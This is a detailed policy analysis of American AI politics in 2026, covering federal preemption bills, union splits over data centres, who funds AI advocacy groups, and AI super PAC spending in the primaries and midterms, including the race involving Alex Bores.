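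### The bills in early December 2026

The proposals from October 2025 to October 2026 differ more on state laws than on whether to have federal safety rules.

| Proposal | Federal safety rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's deal, October 2025 | SB 53's duties plus light testing or rules for developers | Override frontier laws and some others |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks, audits, fines of up to $1 million a day | Override laws on model development for three years |
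| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Override frontier laws, spare child safety |
| Coalition letter, September 2026 | Standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation | Keep them and allow stricter ones |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Unlicensed evaluators, court orders to block a model | Override frontier laws, bar states from suspending models, spare child safety |

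None of these bills had become law by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the 11 would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. Senator Cantwell had published her own framework by October.

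Amodei has again asked the federal government to adopt his rules for frontier AI companies, but on 1 December *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The next day, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still arguing about whether Congress should override the states at all.

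### Has Leicht's forecast held?

Leicht correctly predicted that the coalition could stop preemption but not pass a law of its own. This supports his theory less than it seems to, because most attempts to change policy fail and a divided Congress passes few laws of any kind. LawAI had predicted the same result without assuming that safety groups would lose influence. No one showed that a deal could pass, either. The June draft offered roughly the exchange Leicht had recommended, and industry groups and the unions both opposed it.

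Leicht's forecast about salience has been less accurate. In October 2025 he saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a prominent political issue, and he doubted that "warning shots", meaning alarming but limited accidents, would be enough. After the incidents of summer 2026, Hashim wrote in October that AI safety had become much more politically salient since the June draft appeared. Leicht had already changed his emphasis by July, when he wrote in *The Flood* that AI safety would become "a mainstream concern".

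Safety groups also seem to have kept their place in the coalition. In September, consumer and family organisations signed a letter whose main demands were those of the safety groups. Leicht's deeper worry is that allies would sacrifice frontier rules to save a popular bill. This remains untested because no such bill has come close enough to passing.

The offers to safety groups also improved for a while. Ball's proposal had relied mainly on a national version of SB 53. The June draft added audits and daily fines, and limited preemption to three years. This supports the groups that chose to wait, although the draft has not become law. If waiting makes a federal law twice as valuable but halves its chance of passing, a group gains nothing on average and goes without the law in the meantime. That delay would be more harmful if AI systems became dangerous quickly.

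It has probably become harder to win support for preemption. Writing from the campaign trail, former Democratic congressman Tom Perriello compares it in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026) to the North American trade agreement that many workers blame for lost factory jobs. Leicht expected such a change and saw it as a reason to bargain early. His opponents can cite it as proof that they were right to wait, at least if their main aim was to protect state laws.

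Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. A fairer test of Leicht's argument would be a bill that is a few votes short of passing, and whose sponsors could win those votes by dropping the frontier rules and keeping what unions and parents wanted.

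## Unions divided over job loss and data centres

Safety groups want rules on how companies build the most advanced AI, while unions mostly want rules on how employers use it. Congress could put both into one law. Unions are most divided over data centres, because construction workers earn good wages building them while many other workers expect to lose their jobs to AI.

### What unions ask for

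Unions' first demand is to bargain before an employer automates. AFSCME, the largest union of state and local government workers, insisted in its resolution *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* that AI become one of the "mandatory subjects of bargaining". An employer has to negotiate over such subjects, which include wages, before making changes. This gives workers notice and some leverage but no veto, because the employer doesn't have to reach agreement. It also helps only workers with a union, so unions need laws as well as contracts. In 2025 about 11 percent of construction workers and 5.9 percent of other private-sector workers had a union, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

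Automated management means using software to schedule, score or discipline people. Besides human review, the AFL-CIO wants employers to get workers' consent before collecting data about them and to let them appeal against automated decisions. It also wants workers to be able to overrule the software without punishment, especially when safety is at stake. This particularly matters to nurses, whose union says hospitals are using AI to replace their clinical judgement.

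The contract terms for performers quoted by Bloomberg Government require consent and pay for digital replicas. They also require notice and bargaining over "synthetics", characters that AI generates without copying a particular actor. Consent can't protect performers from synthetics, because there is no individual to ask.

Unions have been vaguer about compensation for people whose jobs disappear. The AFL-CIO's principles call for income support and retraining. Its June convention resolution, *Resolution 7* (2026), demands a stronger safety net and assigns joint responsibility for it to government, employers and technology companies, but doesn't set a benefit level or specify each one's share of the cost. A roadmap from Senator Kelly's office is more specific about who pays, proposing an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund".

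### Why unions disagree about data centres

Data centres account for only 2.3 percent of American construction spending, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), but some local unions depend on them. In Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026), an apprentice electrician in Columbus, Ohio, said data centres made up 60 percent of her local's work. Union members do about a third of data centre construction, roughly three times their share of all construction.

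Most other union members get none of this work, and their unions' positions vary widely.

| Union | Position on a moratorium |
|---|---|
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | Against; in May 2026 it urged members to lobby Congress |
| AFL-CIO | Against; wants union labour and fair payment for energy and water |
| American Federation of Teachers | Does not support one; wants binding environmental limits |
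| AFSCME | Its affiliates should consider supporting state and local ones |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Wants a slowdown; had not endorsed Senator Sanders's bill by June |
| National Nurses United | Supports Sanders's bill |

About half a dozen union leaders stood beside Sanders in April when he called for a national moratorium. Only the nurses' and flight attendants' leaders said they wanted a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union, who was also there, later said her union was "deferring to the AFL-CIO".

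Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and environmental groups object to the gas-fired power plants that many data centre projects need. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 percent in March 2026 to 61 percent in July, in surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Some present-harms groups agree with the residents. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) recommends state moratoriums and a federal one that would last until public protections are in place.

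Don Slaiman, an IBEW official in the Washington area, argues that if unions refuse data centre work, it will go to states where unions are weaker. Stephen Lerner, who organised the Justice for Janitors campaign, thinks construction unions are repeating an old mistake. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he recalls that building Washington's Metro system in the 1970s and 1980s drew union members away from ordinary construction, which non-union firms then took over. He expects the data centre boom to end the same way. Unions represented 80 percent of construction workers at the end of the Second World War, but their decline since then had other causes too. Lerner's advice to join the opposition also offers little to electricians who need work soon.

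Many construction workers also have doubts about data centres. Members of nine locals complained to Labor Notes about 58-hour weeks, poor training for apprentices and the risk that their neighbours would turn against the union. Two used pseudonyms because union officers did not want public criticism of the projects. Labor Notes generally sides with rank-and-file members against union officials, so its interviews may not be typical.

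The AFL-CIO's convention adopted a resolution in favour of "responsible data center growth". It calls for union labour at every stage, lower energy and water use, and labour conditions on any tax breaks. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said the resolution did not go far enough on AI itself. The wording kept the federation together but left member unions free to lobby against each other.

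### The American Infrastructure Alliance

By then, construction unions had begun making deals with technology companies. In March 2026 OpenAI committed $1.5 million over five years to training and recruitment by North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 trades, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). NABTU said the partnership would also cover "policy development" and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). Meta made an agreement with NABTU in August.

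On 28 September, five construction unions and several companies launched the American Infrastructure Alliance, which described itself as the first nationwide coalition of its kind (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). The unions represent electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators. The companies include OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data centre operator, QTS. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the Alliance wants to help state and local officials write data centre standards in 2027 and, in return, avoid moratoriums. Its first campaigns are in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

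The unions gain work, and the companies gain allies whom local officials find harder to dismiss than lobbyists, because union members can attend council meetings as residents. The unions still support regulating AI. After the AFL-CIO's convention, the sheet metal workers' union SMART wrote that it opposed the use of AI for surveillance and exploitation. A group that OpenAI's president helped fund is campaigning for preemption, but SMART can work with OpenAI on construction and still support the AFL-CIO in opposing preemption.

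In the Alliance's poll in Ohio, 67 percent of people had an unfavourable opinion of data centres and 18 percent a favourable one. Those numbers reversed when developers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. An interested party commissioned the poll, but the result should worry unions that hope to slow automation by joining residents' campaigns. If a developer pays for its own electricity, satisfied residents may stop campaigning, leaving office workers no better protected from automation. Communities sometimes reject such offers, however. In Maryland, local politicians shelved a project even though the company had offered $110 million for schools and amenities.

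The Alliance has had little time to affect policy, and opinion was already moving against it. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres in July, and Texas's governor paused new grid connections in August. In November, voters passed 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict data centres. By early December, five states had suspended approvals of new data centres, according to Labor Notes.

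### Colorado and Maine

The clearest case of union opposition defeating a bill comes from Colorado. In 2026, state senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would have imposed clean energy requirements and other restrictions on data centres. Climate Jobs Colorado, a pro-environment coalition that includes the AFL-CIO and the Laborers' International Union, argued that the bill would push construction into neighbouring states such as Wyoming, where data centres might burn fossil fuels. Kipp added tax breaks to win the unions over, but they remained opposed, and she withdrew the bill days before the session ended in May.

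*Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) quotes Kipp as saying the bill "was never going to get through without labor support". She had already rewritten it to satisfy the unions, which suggests that she believed they could stop it, although a sponsor may prefer to blame someone else for a defeat, and the technology industry was also fighting such bills across the country.

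In Maine, unions supported a bill to study restrictions on data centres, but withdrew their support when lawmakers added a ban until November 2027 on data centres larger than 20 megawatts. Maine Conservation Voters championed the amended bill. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, and the House vote to override her, 72 to 65, fell short of the required two-thirds (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

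However, Mills (2026) wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project in Jay that local officials and the regional chamber of commerce supported. Legislators had rejected that exemption 115 to 29 (Bangor Daily News, 2026). If she meant what she wrote, Maine could have had the country's first statewide moratorium despite the unions' opposition. The bill's supporters lost the moratorium by refusing to exempt one project, although the unions' withdrawal may have made it easier for her to veto the bill.

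### Where unions and safety groups cooperate

Unions and safety groups have cooperated most in opposing preemption. They helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026, the AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler told Semafor that state legislatures were "really where the game is" because so little was happening in Washington. Safety groups had the same reason to protect state laws.

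Unions and safety groups could also cooperate on other issues. The AFL-CIO wants employers to test AI systems before and during use, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and companies to be liable for harm. Safety groups make similar demands of developers. But no union signed the safety groups' September letter to the Senate, and the AFL-CIO has not called for a pause in AI development.

One reason may be that unions and safety groups describe the technology differently. In its resolution, the AFL-CIO calls AI "unproven" and "often fundamentally flawed", and argues that employers shouldn't trust it with human work. Safety groups mainly fear systems that are too capable. These views are compatible, since a system can be unreliable at nursing and dangerous at hacking, but the first leads to rules for hospitals that use AI and the second to rules for the laboratories that develop it.

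Construction jobs are another obstacle. A halt to frontier AI would cancel many of the projects that electricians are counting on, so a federation that rejects a data centre moratorium would find it hard to endorse a halt. Safety groups that want only audits and disclosure don't have this problem, but they have a reason to avoid labour's demands, since adding rules on automated management to a frontier bill would lead employers across the economy to oppose it.

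The American Federation of Teachers has come closest to bridging the gap. It helped draft the Pro-Human Declaration and has also worked with OpenAI on a training academy for teachers.

### Could jobs displace catastrophic risk?

If AI starts to replace large numbers of workers, politicians may have little time for anything else. Workers know when they have lost a job, and unions can organise them into a voting bloc. Leicht warned in February 2025 that AI's arrival in the labour market would create a dilemma for safety advocates. That July he added that its effects on work "will look normal before they look existential". Politicians might therefore spend the early years on ordinary unemployment policy, such as retraining or limits on layoffs, without regulating frontier models.

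Messages about jobs did best in the tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, and Shuler promised to make AI "a key driver" of the midterm and presidential elections. But public support doesn't necessarily lead to laws. In June 2025 Leicht said that, on AI and jobs, support was growing "for a policy platform that does not yet exist", and the AFL-CIO's vague promises on compensation suggest that the platform was still partly missing a year later.

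Events in 2026 do not clearly support the prediction. Catastrophic risk became more prominent that summer, after the AI incidents, even as worries about work grew. Data centres were the AI issue that reached most ballots, and fear of layoffs was only one of several reasons people opposed them. Safety advocates who want to slow AI might gain from these campaigns if fewer data centres are built, because that would reduce the computing power available for training, but not if the campaigns only win cheaper electricity for nearby residents.

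### Democrats in Congress

Levy (2026) reported in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that the building trades' support for data centres is forcing Democrats to choose between these unions and progressives. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop all new data centre construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland consulted building trades leaders while drafting the Power for the People Act. His bill would set labour standards, encourage data centres to supply their own electricity and make them cover extra costs, but it would not ban them.

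Even some candidates on the party's left have been careful. Graham Platner, who was running against Mills for the Democratic Senate nomination in Maine, did not criticise her veto. The Bangor Daily News noted that the state's building trades unions, which opposed the ban, had played a major part in his rise.

Sanders also can't count on the AFL-CIO, the largest labour federation, to support his other large proposal, a public fund that would own half of the major AI companies and could pay dividends to Americans. Shuler told Mueller that ceding equity had not "necessarily been our vision" of a better economy for workers.

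Democrats were divided differently over preemption. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the Great American AI Act draft, but the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it the day it was released, and unions and safety groups sided with the commission. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, promised a framework for the party by the end of 2026. Democrats can oppose preemption in that framework without upsetting any major union, but any clear position on a data centre moratorium would upset several.

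### Labour measures by late 2026

| Measure | Position of unions or workers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performers' likeness laws in Tennessee and California | Performers in favour | Passed |
| NO FAKES Act, a federal bill | AFL-CIO in favour | Not passed when the AFL-CIO's convention endorsed it in June 2026 |
| California's SB 7 on automated management | State labour federation in favour | Vetoed in 2025 |
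| Labour conditions on data centre tax breaks | Construction unions in favour | At least 12 states have them |
| Federal data centre moratorium | Nurses in favour, electricians against | Not passed |
| Colorado's data centre restrictions | Construction unions against | Withdrawn in May 2026 |
| Maine's data centre moratorium | Construction unions against | Vetoed in April 2026 |

Construction unions did best in these cases, but they often wanted the same thing as the industry. When SB 7's sponsors asked employers to accept limits on their own software, business opposed them. Labour conditions on tax breaks are also easier to pass because they apply only to companies asking the state for money.

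Unions may find it easier to compromise on data centres than on automation. Labor Notes reported on 3 December that a few senior construction union officers had begun to compromise under pressure from local opposition. Marc Poulos of the operating engineers' union in Illinois has proposed that data centres bring their own power and that the state limit developers' secrecy agreements, according to the Daily Herald. AFSCME's resolution *Data Centers* (2026), which suggests moratoriums, also opposes those agreements and calls for union-style wages and apprenticeships on every project. These terms would not protect workers whose jobs AI replaces once the data centres are built. Poulos said there was "absolutely nothing we can do" to stop that loss.

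## Who pays for AI advocacy, and what the money did in the 2026 elections

The $1.5 million that OpenAI promised the building trades is small by the standards of AI politics in 2026. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for regulation, while technology investors and executives helped a rival network raise more than $140 million. Advocates who stay out of elections mostly rely on foundations or, if they are unions, on members' dues. If all these groups asked the same donors for money, a grant to one could leave less for the others.

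### Mostly separate donors

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, though the funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the new name signals that it now works with more donors. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to AI safety, security and training new people for the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

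The grants it describes are mainly for research. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Safety lobbyists in Washington therefore have much less than $1 billion to spend, although Coefficient Giving recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work there.

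The Future of Life Institute depends less on annual grants. According to the institute, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a large, unconditional donation in 2021 that partly serves as an endowment. The institute spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page. In 2025 it did little fundraising and covered the shortfall from funds that function as an endowment.

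Present-harms groups rely on older foundations with broader interests. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation announced Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative by ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists grants of $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and several others. The initiative averages $100 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, and that money also has to cover education, journalism and the arts.

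Unions pay for their AI work out of dues, and member unions fund the AFL-CIO. A union that hires an AI specialist has less to spend on organising or bargaining, but the hire does not reduce funding for AI safety groups.

The main causes have largely separate donors, so groups should compete directly for money mostly within their own camp. The AI Now Institute is more likely to lose a grant to another Humanity AI applicant than to a laboratory studying alignment. The theory that movements quarrel more when money is scarce fits safety groups poorly at present, because Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff, not money, limits its grants. Present-harms groups may resent the safety camp's greater wealth, but weakening that camp would not redirect its grants to them.

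New donors could change this. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible increase in philanthropic money, though it does not know how large the increase will be or when it will come. Both camps could try to persuade donors who have not yet chosen a cause, and a public argument about which harm matters most might then affect which groups get funded.

### Accusations about donors

Groups with separate donors can still accuse each other of serving those donors. In 2023, critics of the pause letter pointed to Elon Musk's support for the Future of Life Institute. The institute acknowledges that Musk funded its first grants for AI safety research, and says that Buterin's donation helps guarantee its independence. An unconditional endowment makes it harder for any one donor to control the institute, but it also makes the institute accountable to fewer outsiders.

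Anthropic now attracts more of this suspicion. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), in the New York Post, reported that some lawmakers considered the company's safety campaign a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the newspaper that regulation benefits a company "because it hinders your competitors". The strictest duties in California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, fall only on large developers, so the law is a poor way to keep start-ups out, even though a rich company can afford compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. The law could still inconvenience large rivals whose safety procedures are less developed than Anthropic's.

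In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that lobbies for AI safeguards and has several super PACs. The donation was to promote safeguards and transparency. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, when it said that both donations were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any election (Anthropic, 2026).

This restriction is weaker than it looks because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's policy work, the group can put more of its other donations into elections. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell who supplied that money. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to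 Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). After the July gift, Anthropic had therefore supplied at most about 40 percent of the total.

Advocates for other causes have a particular reason to worry about this dependence. Brad Carson, who opposed the preemption in the Great American AI Act as head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also leads Public First Action. In July he told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington agreed on a comprehensive approach (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). He may simply have thought the June draft too weak. But Anthropic, his largest known donor, also accepts narrow preemption in return for strong federal rules, and a civil rights group could reasonably ask whether Carson would resist a deal that Anthropic liked.

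There is no evidence that the donations changed Carson's position. Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's leaked bill in October, so the company's money has not stopped the whole movement from criticising it. But the leading critics worked for other organisations, which makes the episode weak evidence about Public First Action.

OpenAI has used the courts to find out who was funding its critics. Musk had sued the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business, and OpenAI suspected that he was backing some of the non-profits that opposed the plan. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed several of them, including Encode and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

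Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home demanding his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate supporters of SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI had fair questions about Encode's funding. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

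OpenAI was entitled to investigate whether its opponent in court was secretly coordinating a campaign. Messages with legislators about a state bill are harder to connect to that question. A small organisation that receives a subpoena has to pay lawyers even if its files contain nothing of interest, which could discourage others from criticising the company. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53 from becoming law.

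### The election networks

American charities cannot legally support candidates, so election money goes through other kinds of organisation. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4), another type of non-profit, can lobby without limit and do some election work without disclosing its donors.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | Late 2025 |
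| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards; has fought preemption |
| Known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, with restrictions |
| Raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by spring 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent by the end of June | More than $24 million | $20 million |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
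| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |

Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all of the $25 million that Leading the Future's main super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC, according to filings. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that committee more than $2 million.

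Public First has more money than its election filings show. At the end of June, its three super PACs reported about $2.1 million between them, while Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million. But Public First keeps much of its money in its parent non-profit, which had more than $50 million in the spring, according to Carson. The non-profit can pass money to the super PACs when they need it for a race.

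The two networks disagree less about policy than their spending suggests. CNBC found that both support some guardrails and protections for children online. Leading the Future even supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act. They disagree mainly about how far Congress should override the states.

Smaller groups joined each side. Innovation Council Action, backed by White House adviser David Sacks, pledged around $100 million to support deregulation (The Next Web, 2026). The Guardrails Alliance, funded by tech workers, combines AI safety with workers' rights but had only about $400,000 at the end of June. Another committee, Tomorrow Together, spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

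Public First backs candidates from both parties, which can put it at odds with labour. In Nebraska, its network spent $263,000 to help Senator Pete Ricketts in the Republican primary. His opponent in November was Dan Osborn, an independent who had led a strike at a Kellogg's factory. Public First had reason to want Republican allies, since most bills need votes from both parties to pass the Senate, but a union that supported Osborn would still have seen an AI safety group helping his opponent.

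### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a Democratic state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for the open seat in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the June primary would effectively decide the race. According to CNBC, Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul signed.

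By mid-February, the network had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then put in $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). Leading the Future's total eventually passed $8.1 million. Public First's total was about $15 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Pluribus News (2026) counted nearly $19 million from three AI-focused committees that supported Bores.

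These counts differ slightly. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in election records that the two main networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, which would put Public First's share closer to $13 million. This one contest accounted for more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries.

Bores came a close second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

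The $8 million of attacks may have defeated Bores. He lost by a few thousand votes, so the attacks needed to persuade only a small share of voters. But supporters of AI regulation spent more than twice as much on him as Leading the Future spent against him, so he should have won if spending by AI groups alone decided the race.

Calvin thinks the attacks helped Bores. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly carried him into Congress. He noted that the network did not celebrate the defeat. Calvin's own organisation campaigned for the RAISE Act, so he has reason to tell other legislators that the industry's attacks backfire. Much of the rise could also have come from Public First's money or the publicity that any expensive contest attracts. Polls from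 the weeks between the first attacks and Public First's arrival might help separate these effects.

Ordinary politics may best explain the result. Lasher was already the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. With that sum added to Leading the Future's, outside money for and against Bores was about equal. AI may also have decided few votes. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

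Whatever its cause, Bores's defeat did little for Leading the Future's policy aims, because the winner had also sponsored the RAISE Act. Advocates of regulation had spent up to $19 million trying to elect one sponsor of the law over another. Bores knew more about AI policy and would probably have given it more time, but the same money could have supported candidates running against opponents of regulation.

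Both networks were also trying to influence politicians who were not on the ballot. Molly White, who runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would hardly change AI law, but that the spending served as a warning to other candidates of what might happen if they took a side. In New York, Bores, a sponsor of an AI safety law, drew $8 million in attacks and lost, while a less prominent sponsor drew none from the AI industry and won. A cautious legislator might conclude that it is safe to vote for such a bill but not to lead it, while a more ambitious one might notice how much money and fame Bores gained.

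### Advertisements about other things

Some of the industry's advertisements did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one in which American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The closest reference to AI was praise for his support for technology investment to "defeat China". The committee spent about $372,000 on the advertisement, and Gober won his primary.

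Leading the Future's Democratic arm used the opposite message in Utah, telling voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". Each message suited the voters who saw it. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found both messages among more than 300 online video campaigns that the investigative group Bellingcat examined.

Advertisers have good reason to talk about whatever wins votes, especially when their industry is unpopular. An NBC News poll in March found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when the advertisements are about other issues, the election result does not show whether voters accepted or rejected the donor's views on AI.

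One exception was an advertisement that a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, ran in Kansas. The ad promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate the technology for their own benefit. The group backed Senator Roger Marshall, who lost, but it spent only $81,000, so his loss is weak evidence of how well the message worked.

### The November results

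AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, Stan reported, citing White's tracker. The $250 million in some headlines also includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much as the AI groups. The table shows some of the closer general elections in which the two main AI networks spent money, with figures from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

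| Race | Network and spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: about $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost |
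| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Stan gives a higher figure, $4.8 million, for South Carolina, the competitive general election on which the AI industry spent the most. The winner, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Public First called the night's results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its own candidate in Alabama also lost.

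The national swing against Republicans is a simpler explanation for most of these defeats. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). Four of the five Republicans in the table lost, whichever network had supported or opposed them. Public First's success against Evans in Colorado and Leading the Future's failure in South Carolina are equally hard to attribute to the groups' money.

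AI may have contributed to the swing itself. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. This would be evidence that AI had become a voting issue, but residents angry about a local data centre do not necessarily support audits of frontier models.

### Why high win rates say little

Both networks mostly backed winners before November. According to CNBC, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates who had faced primaries by early July won them. Every candidate Public First had backed in its 11 races had won except Bores.

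A group's win record depends on which candidates it chooses. If it backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning anyway, it should expect 19 to win even if its money has no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare each result with what would have happened without the money, which is difficult even in a close race and nearly impossible in a safe one.

The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, shows how much backing favourites can inflate a group's win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its success rate was therefore 91 percent overall but 56 percent in competitive races.

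Leading the Future seems to have followed the same practice in the autumn. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. The super PACs may also have avoided close general elections to save money, since national parties spend heavily in them and a super PAC's contribution makes less difference than in a primary.

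Money spent on a safe seat can still influence policy if the winner feels grateful, or fears that the same donor will fund an opponent next time. According to CNBC, Fairshake's example encouraged the AI industry. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. But President Trump and Republican leaders also supported the crypto industry, so the law might have passed without Fairshake's money.

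Even Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped fund Leading the Future, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, enough to spend as much against a few more candidates as it had spent against Bores.
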